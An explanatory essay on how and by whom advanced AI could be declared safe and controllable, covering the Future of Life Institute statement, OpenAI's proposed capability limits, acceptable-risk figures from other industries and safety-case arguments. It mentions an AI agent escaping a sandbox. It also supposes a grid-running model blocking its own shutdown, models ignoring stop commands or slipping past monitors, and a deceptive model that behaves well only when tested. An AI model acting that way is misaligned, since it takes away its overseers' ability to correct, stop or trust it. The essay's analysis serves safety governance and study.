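# When advanced AI could be declared safe and controllable, and who should decide

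## Why people want advanced AI declared safe before it goes further

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public had also given its support, which the Statement calls "strong public buy-in". The preamble notes that many leading AI companies aim to build such systems within the coming decade, and cites concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction.

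The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on the dangers of powerful technologies since 2014, drew support for its appeal from people who disagree on much else. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists among the first signatories the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former US national security advisor Susan Rice and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The institute has since counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō's copy of the petition. In a national US poll that the institute released with the appeal, 64% of respondents wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current, unregulated course.

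The Statement doesn't set a test that a system would have to pass, or name anyone to decide whether it had passed. Its signatories also differ on how safe a system should be. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, describes the appeal as a simple request for "adequate safety measures". This is a much weaker demand, because a system with adequate safety measures could still be capable of harming people. Descriptions of what would be prohibited also vary slightly. The preamble refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks and Hardin's announcement to "most" of them, and a system could meet the second description well before the first.

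OpenAI, which is trying to build such systems, has since made a similar demand. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman present human control over the future as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want limits that can loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow, and they want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before moving past each of a series of capability thresholds. Their argument for having limits at all, quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that does what people intend, might be so far beyond human understanding that nobody could control it.

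The first test would be whether researchers can still monitor the systems as they grow more capable, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman and Brockman want the same standards for every lab, so that cautious developers do not lose ground to careless ones. They had in mind OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

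The post gives neither an exact threshold nor a way to pass it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it also leaves open where the first limit should sit, who would check that labs keep to the rules, and what would happen to a lab that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since the proposal at least makes monitoring the subject of the first test, and a lab whose staff could no longer follow what a model was doing would plainly have failed it. But Downes is right that nothing in the proposal would stop that lab from carrying on. Altman and Brockman leave society to decide how far AI should eventually surpass human intelligence, but society's decision would be about as hard to identify as the Statement's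 "public buy-in".

Under the Statement, nobody would build superintelligence until the conditions hold, while OpenAI's proposal would let everyone keep building until they reach a threshold. Both would then require someone to show that the system is safe before going further, not just a lack of proof that it is dangerous. Altman had already accepted a version of this in April. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to make sure they had "sufficiently solved" serious problems before proceeding, though he gave no measure of "sufficiently" then either.

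### What developers build and how they test it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today.

Developers build an advanced AI model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the billions of numerical weights inside a neural network until it is good at predicting what comes next in a very large body of data. Nobody programs the model's skills by hand. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of the techniques people associate with modern AI merely harness the intelligence this simpler, less interpretable process produces. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which they give the model tasks, score the results, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is how models learned to reason through a problem in a written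 chain of thought before answering. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates OpenAI's first convincing results with that method to mid-2023; three years later, such models operate computers, collaborate with people and with each other, and carry out research projects.

Pretraining also supplies the yardstick that OpenAI wants labs to share. Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text. Take a text of $N$ tokens (words or fragments of words), and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position $i$. The perplexity is

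$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, meaning that on average it is as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Altman and Brockman call the measure their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it, alongside other evaluations, to tell when a model is nearing a threshold. It is suited to little else, because it doesn't measure whether anybody can monitor the model, and reinforcement learning can add dangerous skills that a score taken at the end of pretraining would miss.

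What a model does with its intelligence depends on its alignment, the degree to which its aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Training shapes behaviour on the training tasks, but developers have to find out whether that behaviour carries over to new situations. They do this largely through evaluations, which are structured tests of a model.

Some evaluations measure a model's capabilities, or what it is able to do, while others measure its propensities, or what it is inclined to do. A model can be very capable of harm but rarely inclined to it, or the other way round. If a model finds a flaw in a company's software and writes a program that exploits it, that one success is enough to establish the capability. A propensity evaluation would test whether the model would attack the company unasked because the attack was a quick way to finish some other task. Propensities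 are harder to establish because they come in degrees and vary with the circumstances.

Existing company policies are based mainly on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or nuclear weapons. Developers then test for those capabilities and use the results to decide on development or deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an independent evaluation organisation, found thresholds of this kind in most of the policies companies had published by 2025. Each company wrote its own thresholds. OpenAI's proposal is new in calling for thresholds that all labs would share.

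### Danger before release

A safety check at the point of sale, as with a new car, doesn't suit frontier models well, because they already act while their developers train and test them. They run code, use tools and pursue goals, often with only a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) between them and other people's systems. Internal deployment usually follows, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model before its public release, or without one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate safeguards for each stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

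Constantin reports that OpenAI's September pause came after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had cited two other signs of growing risk. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy.

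Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that poor security also lets outsiders steal a model, or the recipe for one, that its developer never deployed or even finished building. A check on deployment doesn't prevent this. Westover compares such a check to planning to brake near the edge of a cliff, because the brakes may work more slowly than expected even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is.

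Developers also use their models for AI research, so a new model can start improving its successor before anyone outside the company has seen it. The full form of this loop is known as recursive self-improvement, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wants the law to forbid it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists "speed limits" against it among five principles for legislation. Anthropic has promised, in a passage that Reece quotes, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future ones more capable. The delay is meant to give human researchers some time with a model before it contributes to the next one.

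Nobody has a firm basis for how many days of safety testing to require. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a legal minimum of 10 days that might rise to 90, because problems with long tasks or large groups of cooperating models take longer to surface. Westover's stopgap is six months. annawang would let training continue during the wait, partly because a rule that stopped it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. OpenAI has gone further, at least in writing. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it says developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

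A serious counterargument is that people learn about a technology by using it. In the April principles, Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and calls the worry misplaced in retrospect. That experience led the company to adopt "iterative deployment", a strategy of releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each level of capability. Westover, who wants far stricter limits than Altman, worries that if models are checked only at release, companies will have a reason to keep their best ones internal, and the public will no longer see what AI can do. But these are mostly arguments against relying on release checks alone. They give no reason to skip earlier checks, and a needless fear about GPT-2 is weak evidence about models that may be able to break into well-defended computer systems.

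### The four parts of a declaration

A declaration of safety is a statement, by someone with standing to make it, that a system meets stated safety conditions and may therefore go ahead. It has four parts: the property it claims for the system, the evidence for that property, the judge of whether that evidence is sufficient, and the action it permits. That action might be continued training, internal deployment, release, or the lifting of a ban, and the amount of evidence needed depends greatly on which it is. Two weeks of clean test runs might be enough to let fifty engineers try a model under supervision, but far too little to justify releasing it to a hundred million people.

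The proposals so far address different parts of the question. The last row of the table is the scheme Westover argues against, in which a company must present a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

| Proposal | Property | Evidence | Judge | What a pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement (Future of Life Institute) | Development will be safe and controllable | No particular test | Scientists and the public, through no particular body | Lifting the ban on superintelligence |
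| Shared thresholds (OpenAI) | Sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor | Perplexity and other evaluations to locate the threshold; no set way to pass it | None named | Progress beyond the threshold |
| Waiting period (annawang) | No pass mark, only a minimum time | Safety testing for 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | A legislature sets the wait; an auditor records which version is waiting | Internal use beyond safety testing |
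| Safety-case-based pacing (as Westover describes it) | The model will not cause harm or escape human control | The company's argument | Third-party auditors | Deployment |

More evidence will not always settle whether an AI model should be declared safe, because people who agree on the risk can disagree about whether it is acceptable. Suppose a developer tests a new model on 5,000 simulated office tasks. In six of them, the model tries to get around a restriction, and a monitoring system catches it every time. The developer's head of safety and an outside auditor both accept these figures and estimate about a one-in-200 chance that monitoring will miss a serious attempt in the coming year. The head of safety declares the model safe for internal use because the company can switch it off if something goes wrong. The auditor refuses to do so because internal use would include helping to train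 the next model, where a single missed attempt might be hard to undo. The auditor also thinks a company has no right to accept that risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

Westover imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a given model in a given way would cause direct harm. Even with such a box, Westover would not let its answer alone decide whether a company may continue. Thieves could still steal the company's discoveries, and the box's first warning might come too late for governments to negotiate a pause.

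## What "safe" and "controllable" mean, and how much risk is acceptable

Safety engineers call a product safe when its risk, meaning the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, is acceptable. Acceptable risk is seldom zero. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, and applies it to AI. Under this definition, even if Westover's magic box gave a one-in-a-million chance that a model would cause a disaster next year, the developer would still have to decide whether that risk was acceptable.

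An AI system is therefore safe or unsafe for a stated use, in a stated setting and over a stated period. The system includes the model's tools and safeguards, so a chatbot that gives gardening advice becomes a different system once its owner connects it to a bank account. The period matters because small risks add up. A one-in-10,000 chance of disaster each month comes to about one in 830 over a year and one in 84 over a decade. Ziosi and colleagues also separate inherent risk, which exists before anyone adds safeguards, from residual risk, which remains afterwards. A declaration of safety normally concerns residual risk, and it stops being true if the safeguards fail or a thief runs a stolen copy without them.

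Controllability is people's power to correct, restrict or stop a system, even when it would otherwise act differently. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, count an AI system as controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs, and if it stays useful the rest of the time. For example, if a model runs a city's water pumps, engineers can interrupt it by halting it mid-task, override it by opening a valve it has closed, redirect it by giving it a new goal, and constrain it by barring it from some of the pumps. The usefulness condition excludes a model that is easy to control only because it does nothing.

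The same model would be aligned if it aimed at what the water company wants, such as steady pressure at low cost. It would be reliable if it kept the pressure steady week after week, and contained if its network connection reached only the pumps. It could have any of these properties without the others. An aligned model may be bad at its job, a reliable one may consistently pursue the wrong target, and a contained one could still ignore an order to stop pumping. Li and colleagues focus mainly on the difference between control and alignment. Training a model to prefer safe behaviour makes that behaviour more likely, but it doesn't give anyone a way to stop the model if the training fails.

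Control also depends on the people who are supposed to exercise it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) requires, among other conditions, that operators understand the situation, have usable controls and hold the authority to make final decisions. It extends the idea to organisations and society, through regulators and audit trails. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise treat control as a property of the whole arrangement around an AI system, so they doubt that an off switch would be enough. If a water company has dismissed everyone who could run the pumps by hand, its engineers can still switch off the AI that runs them, but the city will lose its water.

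The word "reliably" in Li and colleagues' definition means that control should persist through long tasks and in new situations. A model told to leave a file alone shouldn't return to it forty steps later. Control must also hold in new situations because people are most likely to need a stop command in an emergency that no tester foresaw.

Large numbers of copies make this harder. Suppose a model ignores a stop command once in 100,000 times, and its developer orders 50,000 running copies to stop. If the failures are independent, there is about a 39% chance that at least one copy keeps running. Assuming independence is optimistic, because the copies share the same weights, so whatever makes one ignore the command could make them all ignore it. A successor model has different weights, so evidence that people could control the old model doesn't automatically apply to the new one, especially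 if the old model helped train it.

### Four difficult cases

If a small model writes malicious software for anyone who asks, but so badly that none of it works, it is safe in that respect only because it is weak. That safety ends once someone makes the model capable enough, for example with further training or better tools. Current company policies rely heavily on this kind of safety, since a model that stays below a capability threshold doesn't trigger the extra safeguards. This is reasonable while the developer keeps testing for the capability. But when a model is too weak to get round its restrictions, its compliance is poor evidence that a stronger successor will comply.

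A well-intentioned model that nobody can stop is aligned but not controllable. For example, a model might run a country's electricity grid, make blackouts rare, and block every attempt to switch it off because a shutdown would endanger hospital patients. It might be safe if only deaths and injuries count as harm and its aims are right and stay right, but nobody could correct those aims if they were wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki also count permanent human disempowerment as a catastrophe, even if people survive and prosper. Altman and Brockman have a similar worry about a perfectly aligned AI that humans can't understand. A declaration of safety therefore has to state which harms it covers and whether loss of control is one of them.

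A model that obeys a malicious owner is controllable, and even aligned in one common sense of the word, because it does what its user intends, but it may still be extremely dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as intended. Better control makes accidents less likely, but it can also make deliberate abuse easier. A malicious owner's power to stop the model doesn't protect anyone else, so calling a model "controllable" means little without specifying who controls it. Other people need some power over the owner, through the developer, a regulator or a court, though any of these could abuse that power too.

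Some models are harmless alone but harmful in large numbers. Suppose 10,000 hospitals each use a copy of the same purchasing model. A rumour spreads that an antibiotic is running short, and every copy orders a sensible two extra weeks' supply. Together, these orders empty the warehouses and cause the shortage. A tester who examined one copy would find nothing wrong with it. Each hospital can cancel its own order, but a hospital that does so alone only leaves itself without the extra supply, and nobody has the authority to halt all the copies at once. In a case like this, the whole population of copies needs to be safe and controllable.

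### How other fields set limits

Other industries have had to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the figure that AI researchers quote most comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) translates this as a probability on the order of $10^{-9}$ (one in a billion) or less per flight hour. The limits are looser for less severe failures, so one that might kill a small number of passengers can be up to a hundred times more likely.

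The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the figure came from. Faults in aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents per ten million flight hours, and the new objective was fewer than one. On the assumption that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each one's share of the objective is

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The resulting figure applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA expressly denies that its values are accident-rate goals. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal for bringing such methods to AI, therefore isn't quite right to present the figure as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, equal to one per 114,155 plane-years. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't accept a calculated $10^{-9}$ if experience indicates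 that the failure can happen.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead compares the risk from a power plant with the risks people already face. According to *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a forum post that collects limits from many industries, the risk a plant adds should be less than 0.1% of the background risk, both for early deaths and for deaths from cancer. If people near a plant had a one-in-2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, the plant should add less than one in two million to that chance. The absolute figures are still based on American death rates from the 1980s.

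Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, divides risks into three regions. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) treats an annual risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Anything in between is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, requires operators in the unacceptable region to cut the risk "almost irrespective of cost".

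HSE finds that these upper limits "rarely bite". British construction workers had about a one-in-21,000 chance of dying at work in 1999/2000, far below the limit for workers. Public concern often matters more, especially about accidents that kill many people at once, for which HSE has a separate criterion.

| Field | What the limit applies to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | One catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
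| US nuclear power | The risk of death that a plant adds for people nearby | 0.1% of the background risk |
| British industry | Death of a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| British industry | Death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| British industry | An accident at a major site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |

### When everyone is at risk at once

Imagine an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths each year is

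$$10^{-6} \times 8.2 \times 10^{9} = 8{,}200$$

Each person's risk is one in a million a year, which is where HSE's broadly acceptable region begins. A regulator who looked only at individual risk might therefore ask for little further action.

HSE's criterion for large accidents gives a very different answer. Fifty deaths at one in 5,000 a year is 0.01 expected deaths a year. Anyone who kept that figure constant would tolerate the death of 8.2 billion people only at a probability of

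$$\frac{0.01}{8.2 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-12}$$

or about one in 820 billion a year. HSE doesn't stretch its criterion this far, and warns that it applies directly only to major industrial installations. Still, the two answers differ by a factor of 820,000, so a developer who borrows a limit from another industry can get almost any verdict by choosing which one to borrow.

The expected number of deaths also doesn't show whether people could learn from an accident. If there were 820,000 chemical sites, each exactly at HSE's limit, the expected number of deaths would also be 8,200 a year. But those deaths would occur in many separate accidents, and after each one the survivors could find the cause and make the other sites safer. Aviation's limits came from such a record of accidents. The AI system would probably kill nobody for a very long time, but its first fatal accident would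 leave no survivors to learn from it.

HSE acknowledges that there is no agreed way to weigh ordinary deaths against the fear of "affecting future generations in an irreversible way". It also believes society considers some consequences too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". Taken literally, this standard would forbid any activity with even the remotest chance of ending humanity, and no evidence could ever show that an activity met it.

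Limits on individual risk are thus too lax to be a target for AI, but they are useful as a ceiling. If AI has more than a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone in a given year, it exposes every person on Earth to more risk than HSE would normally let a factory impose on its neighbours, even before giving extra weight to irreversibility. The forum post on tolerable risk argues that when developers risk everyone's lives and get no second chance, their tolerance for risk should be considerably lower than for the collapse of one skyscraper.

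The aviation figure is also hard to apply to frontier models. The FAA intends its probabilities only for "statistically controllable" hazards. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance, a disciplined process of specifying, checking and verifying the design. A frontier model has no such specification for engineers to check it against, and nobody has a failure rate for it as they do for a hydraulic pump. Testing may also be unable to verify a figure as low as $10^{-9}$.

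### Who has to prove it

All these limits presuppose an estimate of the risk. When nobody has a good one, it matters a lot who has to produce the evidence. The argument for placing that burden on the developer, as OpenAI's proposal does, goes roughly like this:

1. Building frontier AI exposes people to a credible risk of catastrophe, and most of them have neither agreed to it nor any way to avoid it.
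2. Anyone who exposes others to such a risk should first show that it is acceptably small.
3. The developer is best placed to show this, because it controls the system and can run tests that outsiders can't. It also stands to profit from going ahead.
4. If a developer wrongly goes ahead, the harm may be irreversible, whereas people can end a needless delay.
5. So the developer should have to show that the risk is acceptable before going ahead, and should wait if it can't.

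The word "credible" matters because without it, anyone could halt a technology by imagining a disaster. If it meant "proven", the burden would return to outsiders, who would have to demonstrate the danger before the developer had to do anything. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which Bengio chaired, describes this as an "evidence dilemma". AI becomes more capable quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data they may leave society exposed to serious harm. A sensible reading of "credible" would be that informed people can describe how the catastrophe might happen and can't rule it out with the evidence they have.

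Other industries already require people to justify the risks they impose on others. An aircraft manufacturer has to show the FAA that its design complies, and a British chemical company has to demonstrate that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The developer's profit is a good reason both to make it pay for the evidence and not to let it judge that evidence.

The premise about delay is the easiest to attack, because a delay can also do irreversible harm. If AI would speed up the search for new medicines, a delay would mean some people die waiting for them. HSE makes a comparable point about electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more through light, heat and life-support machines.

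Suppose that a year's delay would cost a million lives. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worth it if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than

$$\frac{10^{6}}{8.2 \times 10^{9}} \approx \frac{1}{8{,}200}$$

A year of safety research that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8.2 million expected lives, far more than the million lost by delaying AI for that year. But if the risk were already down to one in a million, the same delay could save at most 8,200 expected lives. The lives lost to delay are therefore a much stronger objection to eliminating tiny risks than to reducing large ones. People would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk if they also counted future generations or doubted that AI would save so many lives.

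Delay might also increase the risk by letting less careful developers take the lead. Suppose a careful company's system would carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, a careless rival's would carry a 3% risk, and whichever system comes first determines the outcome. If the careful company has an 80% chance of being first, the overall risk is 1.4%. If it pauses alone and its chance falls to 40%, the overall risk rises to 2.2%.

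The best reply is that every developer should bear the burden. A common rule would stop the careless company too, and probably for longer, because it would have less evidence of safety to show. Each company can describe itself as the careful one, so an exemption for careful developers would soon cover the whole industry. The objection is still strong when a company pauses alone or a country can't get others to adopt its rules. That is a reason to seek an agreement and ways to enforce it, but it doesn't show that any of the systems is safe.

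*upper bounds on tolerable risk* responds more briefly to the objection that delay is harmful, arguing that humanity faces no looming existential threat against which superintelligence is "our only hope". This is a fair answer to someone who would gamble on superintelligence to save humanity, but not to a patient with an incurable disease, for whom superintelligence might well be the only hope. Developers could help many such patients by using less powerful AI for medical research, which would require less proof of safety because less could go wrong.

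### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Much of the dispute over delay is about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is and how much another year of research would lower the risk. How much risk is tolerable, and for whom, is a question of values. Specialists should be better than other people at estimating the danger from a new model, but that doesn't make them better judges of how much danger a farmer in Malawi should accept.

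HSE, for example, tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for the public, a ratio that no measurement could have produced. It says its limits came out of deliberation and negotiation and reflect "the value preferences of stakeholders". Its criterion for accidents with 50 deaths goes back to industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to the people living nearby, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements.

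The distinction between workers and the public also applies to AI. Engineers at an AI laboratory choose their jobs, know something about the danger and may own shares in the company. Most of the people who would die in a global catastrophe have none of these advantages. More accurate risk estimates wouldn't settle who has the right to set a risk limit on their behalf, because that is a political question.

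In practice, values also affect the estimates. Suppose three teams put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000, one in 50,000 and one in two million. Choosing to compare the highest figure with the limit is a decision to be cautious, even if it appears in a technical appendix. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with some of this openly by requiring a safety margin for weak tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that someone might get around, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. Companies' own policies often lack such a margin.

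*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) covered 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society in autumn 2024. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk were lacking. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold. The possible grounds in the survey were expert opinion, people's preferences, cost-benefit analysis and limits from other industries, which could lead to very different thresholds.

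### Proposed numbers for AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Most of the thresholds in use are based on capability, which Ziosi and colleagues call a proxy for risk. This proxy can mislead because risk also depends on how a model is deployed. A model that is good at hacking poses more risk if anonymous strangers can use it than if only 200 vetted security staff can.

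*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes limiting the risk directly. Under its template, an AI system must not add more than Y percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of economic damage. The paper describes such thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds but harder to use, and the template gives no values for X or Y. The EU Code also uses letters instead of numbers in one of its example risk estimates, a grid that pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

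*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that, in the long term, developers express their risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. Its example, which is an illustration and not a recommended limit, is a "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The example is incomplete because "damage" could mean anything from an hour without power in one suburb to a national blackout. If the damage killed 50 people, 10% a year would be 500 times HSE's limit for a major industrial site. Vague definitions of severity are a common weakness. Google DeepMind, for example, does not define "severe harm".

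When the framework appeared in February 2025, no developer had explicitly set such a tolerance. One company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), instead bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Under that wording, a model might stay below the threshold if a rival's model would help the attacker just as much.

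Ziosi and colleagues call this approach marginal risk. A developer measures only the difference between a new model's risk and some baseline, such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's. European transport regulators use a similar rule, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing ones. The rule works for trains because people already accept the safety of the existing system. In AI, the baseline can become more dangerous every few months. If each new model may add 10% to the risk of the last, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6, although no single release looks alarming.

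A fixed limit on the total risk would prevent this drift, but someone would have to divide it up, as aviation did among its 100 failure conditions. Suppose the world tolerated a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and 20 developers each ran five systems capable of causing one. Split equally, the limit would allow each system a one-in-100-million chance a year. Developers would then have to divide each system's share among the ways it could cause a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an escape from human control. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies usually judge such risks one at a time and often give no rule for adding them up.

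## How a safety case argues that a system is safe

Once somebody has set a limit on risk, a developer needs to argue that its system stays below it. A safety case is that argument, written down so that other people can check it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition under which the argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

Suppose a software company wants to let 200 of its engineers use a new coding model. The safety case begins with a top claim, such as "this version of the model will not cause a loss of more than $10 million while these engineers use it over the next three months". This claim specifies the system, the setting, the period and the harm. Its author then splits it into sub-claims that are easier to check. The model might delete the company's code, leak it, or add a flaw that hackers later exploit. The author has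 to claim that each is unlikely enough, and also that the model has no other way to lose the company $10 million, which may be the hardest claim to support.

Evidence about deletion might come from a drill in which staff restored all the code from backups in 40 minutes. The author also has to explain that the drill matters because a company that can restore its code this quickly won't lose $10 million when a model deletes it. This reasoning is easy to leave out because it often seems obvious.

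A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would weaken or overturn a step in the case. One defeater might show that a sub-claim is false, for example if the model can delete the backups too. Another might undermine the evidence, such as if staff held the drill on a Sunday when nobody else was using the servers. The author can answer a defeater with more evidence or narrow the claim to avoid it. If neither works, the author has to estimate the remaining risk and justify accepting it.

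Small doubts add up. If the top claim depends on ten independent sub-claims, and the author is 95% sure of each, the probability that all ten are true is only

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

A manager who approved the sub-claims one at a time might be happy with every one of them and never notice this.

A safety case should also state when it expires. The top claim would no longer cover the system after a new version of the model, a new tool or an expansion from 200 engineers to 20,000. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) want safety cases to name such triggers in advance, along with jumps in capability and new information about threats. Otherwise, they warn, even a good case "degrades silently" as the system and its surroundings change.

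Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. After fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government also required them for offshore installations. Safety cases suit a style of regulation with fewer detailed rules, in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that it has met that goal. People now write them for hospitals, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning.

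AI researchers took up the method in earnest in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases. It also urged governments to consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

In a 2024 paper that much of this work builds on, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. A developer can combine them, but each needs different evidence.

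An inability argument claims that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. The developer must identify the abilities the harm requires and show that the model lacks at least one of them, even when testers give it good tools and do their best to draw the ability out. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provides an example of this kind of argument for cyberattacks. The main advantage of an inability argument is that nobody has to know what the model is inclined to do. But it won't hold for long, because developers are trying to make their models more capable. For example, a company that sells its model to banks for finding vulnerabilities in their software would struggle to claim that the model is too weak to break into a bank's systems.

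If the model does have the ability, the developer can argue from control, claiming that safeguards would stop any attempt. The evidence comes from attacks on those safeguards by human experts, or by a copy of the model under orders to defeat them. The developer also has to say what happens after an alarm. Suppose a monitor independently catches 99% of attempts. If the company shuts the model down the first time it catches one, the model has about a 1% chance of ever succeeding. If the company only blocks each attempt and lets the model carry on, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

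$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

A control argument still depends on the model being unable to get past the safeguards. It therefore holds for more capable models than a plain inability argument does, but it fails in much the same way, once the model is better at finding gaps in the safeguards than the people and weaker models checking for them.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm and get away with it, but argues that it wouldn't. This requires evidence about how the model behaves when it believes nobody can stop it. Ordinary tests provide little of that evidence, because an honest model and a deceptive one that recognised the test would both behave well. The problem gets worse as models become better at telling tests from real work. A developer might reasonably believe there is an 80% chance that its model is trustworthy and still have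 no safety case, because its measurements would have come out the same if the model were untrustworthy.

Deference means relying on a credible AI adviser that judges the model to be safe. It may become tempting when models are too complicated for people to assess. The developer would need a record of the adviser's judgements on questions where people can check the answers, and a reason to expect it to be equally honest where they can't. The second requirement calls for a trustworthiness argument about the adviser itself. If the adviser was trained in a similar way on similar data, it may also share the faults it is supposed to detect, and people who rely on it because they can't assess the model themselves would struggle to notice.

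As models become more capable, developers therefore come to rely less on arguments they can test fairly directly and more on arguments that depend on a model's good intentions. The evidence for these arguments is weaker, even though mistakes about more capable models are more dangerous.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

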